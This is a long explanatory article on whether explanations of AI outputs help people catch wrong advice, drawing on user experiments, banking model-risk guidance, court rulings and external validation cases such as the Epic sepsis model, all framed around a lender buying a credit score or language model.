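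The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves and so learned to be more careful. The researchers also tested a display that explained two possible answers when the AI's confidence was low and only its top answer when its confidence was high. People agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

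Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. With the best version of that display, in which experts wrote the explanations, 70% of people judging beers said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either case. A buyer that chooses an explanation tool by asking staff which one they find most helpful could easily pay for one that does not improve their decisions.

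A single confidence score is also quicker to read than an explanation, and the lender can check its calibration on past cases. Of the 90 participants who said they used the confidence score, 27% set an explicit threshold, most often between 80% and 100%, below which they were inclined to distrust the AI. This rule works only if the AI is less accurate when its confidence score is low, and it does not catch mistakes that come with a high score.

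### Clinicians and a biased model

One might expect professionals to get more out of an explanation than online workers judging beer reviews. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

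Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with an AI model's advice. For three of the six, the researchers used a model that they had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anybody aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. Working alone, they were right 73.0% of the time, and the advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

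| | AI advice only | AI advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but even at the top of that range, the heatmaps would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

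These heatmaps did point to the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as the low bone density that comes with age. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone is no evidence of pneumonia, and give the recommendation less weight. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. Technical testers who know a model's likely faults may do better, but most users of a bought system, like these clinicians, don't have that knowledge.

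Other medical studies are smaller. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The experiment was one of eight studies, about 16% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

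*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports slightly more encouraging results for software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, users' confidence in their diagnosis fell by 0.154 on the study's scale with explanations and by 0.056 without them. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences are in the direction a useful explanation should produce, but the standard errors were large. Accuracy also followed similar trends in the two groups, so any change in confidence doesn't seem to have improved users' diagnoses.

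### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from a maze task, which is very different from lending. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups, the explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and this path crossed a wall when the AI was wrong.

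In small and medium-sized mazes, people who saw the path accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't. In large mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer. The researchers then wrote the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but was tedious to follow. People who saw the list did no better than people who had no explanation. Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

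Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, perhaps without being aware of it, so overreliance is not a fixed human weakness. As this account predicts, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In a further experiment, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to use and on explanations for harder mazes.

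In a simplified version of this account, a person who accepts advice without checking expects to lose

p × L

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong and L is what a mistake would cost her. Checking costs an amount C, and doing the whole task herself costs T. If a check always finds the mistake, she has a reason to check only when C is smaller than both p × L and T. An explanation changes her behaviour only if it brings C below both.

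Suppose 10% of the language model's advice is wrong, and the case handler spends an average of 100 minutes on rework and complaints for each mistake she accepts. If she accepts all the advice unchecked, she loses an average of 10 minutes per case. A full review of the file takes 30 minutes, and comparing every item in a feature attribution with the file takes 20. Both take longer than 10 minutes, so she accepts the advice. If the advice instead links to the line in the bank statement that supports its main claim, and she can check this in three minutes, the claim is worth checking.

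She therefore has less reason to check as the product improves. If the vendor reduces the error rate from 10% to 2%, her expected loss falls to two minutes, and even the three-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. She will accept nearly all of the remaining mistakes. The lender may want her to check anyway, because a bad loan costs it £4,000 and causes her only some trouble, perhaps a year later. It can give her more time for each file, or review a sample of her decisions so that accepting a mistake matters more to her.

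The maze also differs from a credit file in that the highlighted path is a proposed proof that the exit is correct, and anyone who can see the walls can check it. This difference probably explains much of the result. With a feature attribution, the case handler can check that the missed payment is in the applicant's record, but she can't tell from the file whether 21.25 points is the right weight for it. The maze experiments are therefore good evidence for explanations that contain something the user can verify, but only weak evidence for Shapley values or LIME.

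This also fits what people did with written arguments. Few of Bansal and colleagues' participants said they used explanations to check the AI's recommendation, and only 2% said so for the logic questions. Checking a written argument about a logic question can take about as much thought as answering the question.

A designer can make a check harder to skip rather than easier to do, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures like this made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice, which cancelled much of the benefit. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

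Citations, which users of language models often see, are another way to make outputs easier to check, but none of the experiments described here compared them with explanations. The cost-benefit account predicts that citations will help if opening the source and finding the passage takes much less time than doing the task, and that busy staff will ignore a link to a 60-page policy.

### What the combined studies show

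Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed these results, and the researchers suggest that the field might put less effort into studying them.

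Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than those of the AI alone (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a skilled underwriter might catch more mistakes without an explanation than a novice would with one.

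An average across so many experiments can hide conditions in which explanations do help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and separated those that told participants the right answer after each case from those that did not. These results compare people with AI help against the better of the two alone, in experiments that included explanations:

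| | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without the right answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with the right answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In experiments without explanations, telling people the right answers made no clear difference. One reading is that explanations become useful once people can learn which kinds tend to come with mistakes. If a clinician sees several wrong diagnoses where the explanation highlights the bones, she may start to distrust the next diagnosis explained that way.

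This is plausible, but only 24 results have both features, and their interval includes zero. None of the original studies varied the feedback at random, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. Bansal and colleagues' study also provides some evidence against it. Participants apparently learned when they had answered wrongly, since some described changing their approach after a few mistakes, but explanations still helped them no more than a confidence score did.

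A case handler who works with a default score gets almost no such feedback, because outcomes arrive late or not at all. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. In this respect, her job may be more like the experiments without feedback, where explanations did worst. The lender could partly make up for the missing feedback by training staff on old files with known outcomes.

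### Do language models change the result?

Most of these studies used older technology. The apartment prices came from a linear regression, the maze suggestions from a simulation, and the diagnoses from image classifiers. A language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to use than a heatmap or might only be more persuasive.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover the newer systems in *AutoAnalysis*. They built software in which AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the overall pattern was much the same as in their earlier analysis. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

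This time, unlike in 2024, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This doesn't show that explanations help people catch wrong outputs, because people can also gain more by agreeing more often with an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues found that gains were larger when the AI was stronger on its own. Telling the two effects apart would require counting how often people accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones, as in the table at the start of this section.

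The result also warrants some caution because the studies that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Their software may also have misread some papers, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### Staff who use a product for months

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the 2024 analysis lasted a single session, with no practice and a median of 30 cases. A case handler might see 30 files in a day or two and use the same product for a year. Over that time she could learn where the advice tends to go wrong, or stop reading the explanations. A half-hour experiment can't show which will happen. Vaccaro and colleagues note similar limits in both of their analyses. In 2024 they warned that the tasks researchers choose may not represent practical use, and in 2026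 that their estimates do not cover longer-term effects such as learning and the loss of skills.

Mistakes are also much more common in these experiments than a buyer would hope for in a product. The maze AI was wrong 20% of the time, and half of the AI advice the clinicians saw came from the biased model. If only one output in a hundred is wrong, people may pay less attention, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Experiments also usually keep the same model throughout, whereas a vendor can update its product, and what staff have learned about its weaknesses may then no longer apply.

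Experiments with professionals can be too small to show whether explanations help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned physicians to work alone or with a language model's advice in one of three formats. Each group had 23 to 30 physicians. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any average effect in the analyses above.

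A lender can get better evidence about its own staff by running an experiment. It could randomly choose which case handlers see explanations, and give everyone some test files where the advice contains a known mistake, such as a debt figure that doesn't match the credit report. It would count how many of these mistakes each group accepts and how much correct advice each group rejects. It would also correct any wrong decisions before they reach a customer. If each group handles 200 planted mistakes and accepts about half, the margin of error on the difference between their acceptance rates is roughly 10 percentage points, and somewhat more if a few careless people account for most of the acceptances. Repeating the count after six months would show whether the explanations still help once staff are used to them.

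## What do organisations and regulators rely on besides explanations?

The lender is responsible for the loans it refuses, no matter who built the score. In October 2026 the FCA published its first observations on good and poor AI practice. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, stressed that firms should know who is accountable and that senior managers are personally responsible for AI systems. These managers need evidence that the score is right often enough for the lender's own customers, and a feature attribution doesn't provide it. Supervisors have rules about what a buyer should know before it uses a model, and buyers can run their own tests, often without knowing how the model works.

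### How much a buyer must understand

Bank supervisors cover purchased models in their guidance on "model risk management", which is how banks should approve, test and monitor models. In September 2025 Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared this guidance in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Banks generally have to meet the same requirements for a vendor's model as for their own, but the countries differ on what a bank should do when the vendor won't disclose enough about its model.

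The US guidance then in force, from 2011, accepted that a bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs) and on benchmarking against other models. Japan's 2021 principles acknowledge that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model with the best information available. The 2022 Emirati standards are much stricter and treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

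Taken literally, the Emirati rule would stop a bank from buying any large language model, since nobody fully understands one. The rule's effect in practice depends largely on what a supervisor accepts as full understanding. The Japanese rule is too lenient, because if banks only have to use the information they can get, a vendor that discloses less faces an easier check.

In April 2026 three US agencies replaced the earlier rule with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but applies the same principles to vendors' models. Under the guidance, sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with real outcomes over time. The section on vendors no longer mentions sensitivity analysis or benchmarking,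 but elsewhere the guidance suggests benchmarking and "interpretability measures" for models whose theory is impractical to evaluate.

The new guidance is also narrower and softer than the 2025 comparison might suggest. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and also AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a handbook booklet on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that booklet for the requirement that a bank decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its use. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones, so more guidance may follow. For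 now, the US approach puts more weight on outcomes, which a buyer can check without the vendor's permission, but it excludes the systems that buyers probably understand least.

Canada's guideline was still a draft in the 2025 comparison, but the regulator has since published a final version that takes effect in May 2027.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that this kind of guidance requires the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Banks have to check risky models more often and more intensively, and complexity is one factor that makes a model count as risky.

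### When supervisors might accept less explanation

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives more specific advice on explanation tools in a July 2025 paper on AI, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The paper suggests that an insurer could use a complex system only alongside a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tool's limitations. If the risk is high or the tool is inadequate, the insurer could consider a simpler model. If that still doesn't give the desired explainability, the insurer should document other controls, such as better data management and human oversight.

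This sequence is sensible, but according to the paper, the tools should increase trust as well as transparency, and a Shapley value alone doesn't justify greater trust.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further, arguing that supervisors should openly recognise a possible trade-off between explainability and performance. A supervisor could first require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs. It could then allow the model to fall somewhat short of explainability standards if it is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler alternatives. They argue that banning such models could stop banks from managing risks well and serving customers better.

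Their conditions are that the shortfall in explainability is limited and that the bank has safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable and repeatable, continuing monitoring and human oversight. They also suggest circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme conditions. For models that calculate a bank's minimum capital, they suggest allowing complex methods only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter floor under the results.

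The argument is reasonable if the complex model can be shown to be better. For a bought model, the buyer or an independent tester has to show this, because a vendor's own comparison covers the vendor's data and whichever simple model the vendor chose to beat. Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people in experiments often accept wrong outputs. A circuit breaker is useful only if the lender has an alternative when the score is switched off. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud provider, even though many rated these relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace.

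### What an applicant can learn about an outside score

Supervisors can ask a bank for documents and tests, but a credit applicant usually has only the refusal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025) how this right applies to credit scores produced by an outside company.

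A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that her credit was not good enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

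That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court wanted people to be able to check their data and contest the decision. If the lender gave its refused applicant counterfactuals for both her debt and her missed payment, they would help her do so.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected a blanket exclusion of this kind. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides whether the applicant may see it by weighing her interests against the company's in that case. The applicant might therefore never see the information.

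The right to an explanation depends on who made the decision. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The vendor, which has the model, can then owe the explanation directly. If the lender's staff make a real decision of their own, the right may not apply. UK courts may take these judgments into account but don't have to follow them.

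### Checking 200 outputs

The most direct test of an output is to find out whether it was right. Suppose the lender picks 200 pieces of its language model's advice at random, and senior underwriters who haven't seen the advice decide each case under the lending policy. They disagree with the model on 12 of the 200, an error rate of 6%. The true rate for all the model's advice could be higher or lower. If p is the observed rate, n is the number checked and z is 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) runs between the two values of

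[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 200, this gives a range of 3.5% to 10.2%. If the lender had set a limit of 5% beforehand, the test would not show whether the model meets it. The lender would need to check about 2,200 outputs to narrow the margin to about one percentage point either way. Even with no errors in 200 outputs, it could be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1.5%.

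The calculation accounts for chance but not for an unrepresentative sample. If the 200 cases were chosen because they worried a case handler, the measured error rate will probably be too high, and if they are all from last March, it may be a poor guide to Christmas lending. The underwriters can also be wrong. The lender could have two of them decide each case separately and see how often they disagree, because a model can't reasonably be expected to match a standard that the experts don't share. Newer uses of generative AI may have no ready-made right answers to test against, a problem that Singapore's financial regulator has raised, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

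An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants are self-employed and account for six of the 12 errors. The error rate is then 15% for the self-employed and just under 4% for everybody else. The intervals are wide (7% to 29%, and 2% to 8%), but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the lender had looked at ten groups, though, it would have roughly a 15% chance of finding such a split even if the model were equally accurate for all of them. The lender should therefore choose the groups that matter before looking at the results, and check any unexpected difference on a new sample. A random sample of 200 may contain only two or three people from a small group, so the lender may have to sample that group separately.

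### Testing a probability

To check default scores, the lender has to look at a group of past borrowers together. It can add up their scores to get the number of defaults the vendor's model predicted. Suppose the scores for 1,000 loans add up to 120, but 168 borrowers defaulted. If the scores were right and the defaults independent, the actual number would typically differ from 120 by about ten, so a gap of 48 is very unlikely to be luck.

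The lender can correct this without the vendor's help. If borrowers who score about 0.10 default 14% of the time, it can treat 0.10 as 0.14. The US guidance calls this kind of adjustment an overlay and mentions it as one use for outcome data. The correction leaves the order of the applicants unchanged, so it can't repair a score that ranks them badly. It also has to hold for each group the lender cares about. A score that is twice as high as it should be for salaried borrowers and half as high as it should be for the self-employed could still predict about the right total number of defaults.

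All of this covers only people who got a loan. To learn about people it would normally refuse, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants whose predicted risk is just above its cutoff. At the earlier figures, a loan to somebody with an 18% risk of default loses £228 on average, so 100 of these loans would cost about £22,800. That is expensive for a small lender, but it's one of the few ways to find out whether using the score leads it to refuse good customers. The lender would also have to consider whether borrowers who default would be worse off than if it had refused them.

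### Changed inputs and a simple rival

The lender can carry out sensitivity analysis without outcome data. It decides in advance how the score should respond to a change, then submits altered records to check. For example, it could add one missed payment to each of 1,000 past applications and count how often the predicted risk falls. It could also change incomes by £1 and look for large jumps in the score. Many explanation methods use the same queries, but sensitivity analysis compares the results with a requirement instead of summarising them. A failure gives the lender a specific fault to raise with the vendor. A pass is weaker evidence, because a score can respond to every change in the right direction and still be far too high.

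For a language model, the simplest version is to submit the same file twice. In the earlier example of the applicant who had been in hospital, 68% of runs ended in "refer", so two runs of her file would agree about 56% of the time. If one of the two answers is right under the policy, the model gives it at most 68% of the time, and the lender can learn this without knowing which answer it is.

Comparing the vendor's product with a simple benchmark model shows whether it predicts any better. The lender can fit a short scorecard to its own past loans, then test both the scorecard and the vendor's score on loans it kept aside. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports such a comparison for COMPAS, the criminal-justice score discussed earlier. A linear model using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time,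 against 65% for COMPAS. The vendor disputed the study, but a buyer who saw a similar result on its own cases would want to know what the product added.

The benchmark stays useful after the purchase. If the two scores for an application differ widely, a person can review it before the lender decides. If the vendor's system fails, the lender can use the scorecard until it recovers.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

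Buyers can learn a lot by testing a model on their own cases. One example is a model that Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, developed to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems, dating from 2013 to 2015.

Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

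At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have triggered alerts for 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model also added little to what staff already knew, because it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the analysis and tuning that a hospital needs to do before it uses the model, and that customers could see the formula and its inputs. A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, but the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so choosing a better one could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76. The researchers' definition of sepsis may account for some of the gap, as it differed from the one Epic had used to build the model. If so, hospitals would still have needed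 to know that the published figure depended on the definition. They couldn't learn this from the formula, because finding it out required patients' records and a considered decision about which patients had sepsis.

A simple comparison with outcomes can also miss whether predictions came early enough to be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) measured how the model's accuracy depended on when its predictions were made. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell close to 0.5 when the analysis also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have learned partly from signs of the clinicians' suspicions, such as the tests and drugs they ordered. A hospital that checked its scores at the end of each stay could have concluded that the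 model was good, even though it gave little useful warning. A buyer should therefore test an output as it stood when somebody had to act on it.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results are strong evidence about the original version at one hospital, but they can't show how well the new version works. A hospital that trains the model on its own data in effect has a new model to test.

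### When a test result expires

Epic's overhaul was public, but a buyer may not be told about a smaller update. If the same record always gets the same score, the lender can easily detect updates by resubmitting a fixed set of records every morning. Any difference in the scores means that something has changed. If an update affects one applicant in four, as in the earlier example, 50 random records will almost certainly catch it. If it affects only one in a hundred, 50 records will miss it 61% of the time, and the lender would need about 300 for a 95% chance of catching it.

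Language models are harder to monitor because their answers vary even when nothing has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. An earlier draft tested only prime numbers and reported a fall from 98% to 2%. Because the choice of questions affected the result so much, a lender should build its fixed test from files like the ones it handles. Both models are long obsolete, but vendors still update products without renaming them.

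Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more general test in *Model Equality Testing*. The user collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, from a reference version of the model and from the service being checked. The test then measures how alike any two answers to the same prompt are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. Write k for this likeness and calculate

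D = average k(reference, reference) + average k(service, service) − 2 × average k(reference, service)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer from the service should be about as similar to a reference answer as two reference answers are to each other, and D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the user shuffles the labels many times and recalculates D each time.

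The researchers tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by compressing the weights, which saves money, or by training them further. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it typically detected the alteration 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A buyer who had validated the published model and then used one of those 11 services would have been relying on tests of a model that behaved differently. The differences don't show that the services were worse or that anyone meant to mislead customers.

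The researchers used Meta's published weights as a reference, which a buyer of a closed model doesn't have. The buyer can instead store several hundred answers on the day it approves the product and compare later answers with them. It would then learn whether the product has changed since that day, but not which model it was using in the first place. The method also has limits against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that text-only tests struggle to detect subtle substitutions, such as sending a fraction of queries to a cheaper model.

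Some vendors let customers choose a dated version and keep using it, which is better than trying to detect changes afterwards. But vendors eventually retire old versions. The lender should run its 200-case check on the replacement before that happens, and its contract should give it enough notice to do so. The lender and vendor also need to agree on what counts as a change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that this is unclear for AI models, some of which update automatically as new data arrive.

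### Testing the whole system

The score or language model is often only one part of the lender's system, which might also search the lending policy, add the results to a prompt and filter the model's answer. The AI Consortium, a forum of UK regulators and industry, has a working group on explainability in generative AI that considers the whole system. In the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026, the group defines explainability by outcomes, as understanding how decisions are made and whether the system behaves as intended. Members wanted firms to test both the whole system and its parts, since suppliers can update the parts independently.

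So a correct answer on a test file doesn't show the lender that every part works. The search might have found an out-of-date policy that happened to set the same debt limit as the current one. If the advice fails the earlier test with a changed debt limit, the lender can check the search results to see whether the search or the model caused the failure.

Members of the consortium also stressed outcome-based validation and stronger oversight of vendors. They thought that UK banks often have to classify generative systems as high-risk, which makes it hard to apply proportionate controls. They suggested that the rating take safeguards into account. One member proposed separate guidance for companies that build models and companies that use them. This would suit buyers, who don't see the training data and have little use for instructions about it. Another group set out steps for a firm to follow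 when outputs no longer match its expectations, starting with identifying the type of failure and the signals that reveal it. The regulators have not adopted these views as policy, and many of the members work for banks or technology companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

The consortium planned a final publication for later in 2026. A German news summary, Head Topics' *Bank of England*, describes a report from a Bank of England expert panel that is probably this publication. The panel warned that many organisations depend on relatively few AI providers, that switching providers will probably not become easier as fast as the technology spreads, and that more transparency is needed. This dependence also limits the usefulness of a buyer's own tests, because a lender that finds a fault in its vendor's model may have few other vendors to turn to, and these may build on the same underlying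 model.

Supervisors may eventually have better tools. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors examine the AI models banks use and assess their fairness and robustness. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA are partners. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that the partners planned to spend a year consulting the banking industry. In August 2025 the project was still under way and had no results to report.

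The project combines explanation methods with tests of risk, so it could show how much each adds to the other. It is not meant to set standards, and it leaves banks responsible for explaining their own models. A supervisor may be able to demand information that a vendor would refuse to give a small lender.

### Choosing a model that people can read

A buyer can sometimes refuse to buy an opaque model rather than try to explain and test it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, Rudin (2019) argues for doing this when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched a model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of applicants, a case handler cannot tell whether a particular applicant is among the other 10%.

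Rudin also argues that buyers don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read, at least when the data consist of meaningful named inputs like the lender's. Her example is again a comparison with COMPAS, in which a short list of rules is about as accurate on the Florida data. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three. Anyone can apply these rules by hand and see that they treat young men harshly.

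Reading a model can reveal a fault that tests on past outcomes would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia by adding up curves for single inputs and terms for pairs of inputs. Tan and colleagues later used the same form to imitate commercial scores. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.85. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so the asthma term would have improved the model's results in a test on past outcomes. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have discharged patients with asthma. Since asthma had its own visible term, doctors could spot the problem and remove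 it.

This advantage depends on the reader recognising when a term is wrong, but people who saw a formula in the apartment-price experiments were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. It also depends on the model being short. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules, so a scorecard with 300 inputs may be interpretable in principle but too long for a case handler to take in.

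The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect complex models to perform better in some uses, though they note the view in a Canadian report that such models don't always do so. The answer probably varies with the data, so the lender should run the benchmark comparison described above. Suppose that at the same approval rate, the vendor's score would have led to three fewer defaults per 1,000 loans than a readable scorecard. Replacing a default with a good loan is worth £4,600 to the lender (the £4,000 loss avoided plus the £600 earned), so the vendor's score would be worth £13,800 per 1,000 loans before its fee. However, a difference of three defaults in 1,000 loans could easily be due to chance.

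The scorecard looks like the better choice when the gain is this small and uncertain. The lender could tell the refused applicant exactly how it reached her score, and nobody else could change the formula without the lender's knowledge. The lender would still have to compare the scorecard's predictions with its borrowers' defaults. No readable substitute has abilities similar to those of the language model that reads whole files. But the lender could use that model only to copy facts from each file into a form, have staff check a sample of the entries against the documents, and calculate the score with the scorecard.
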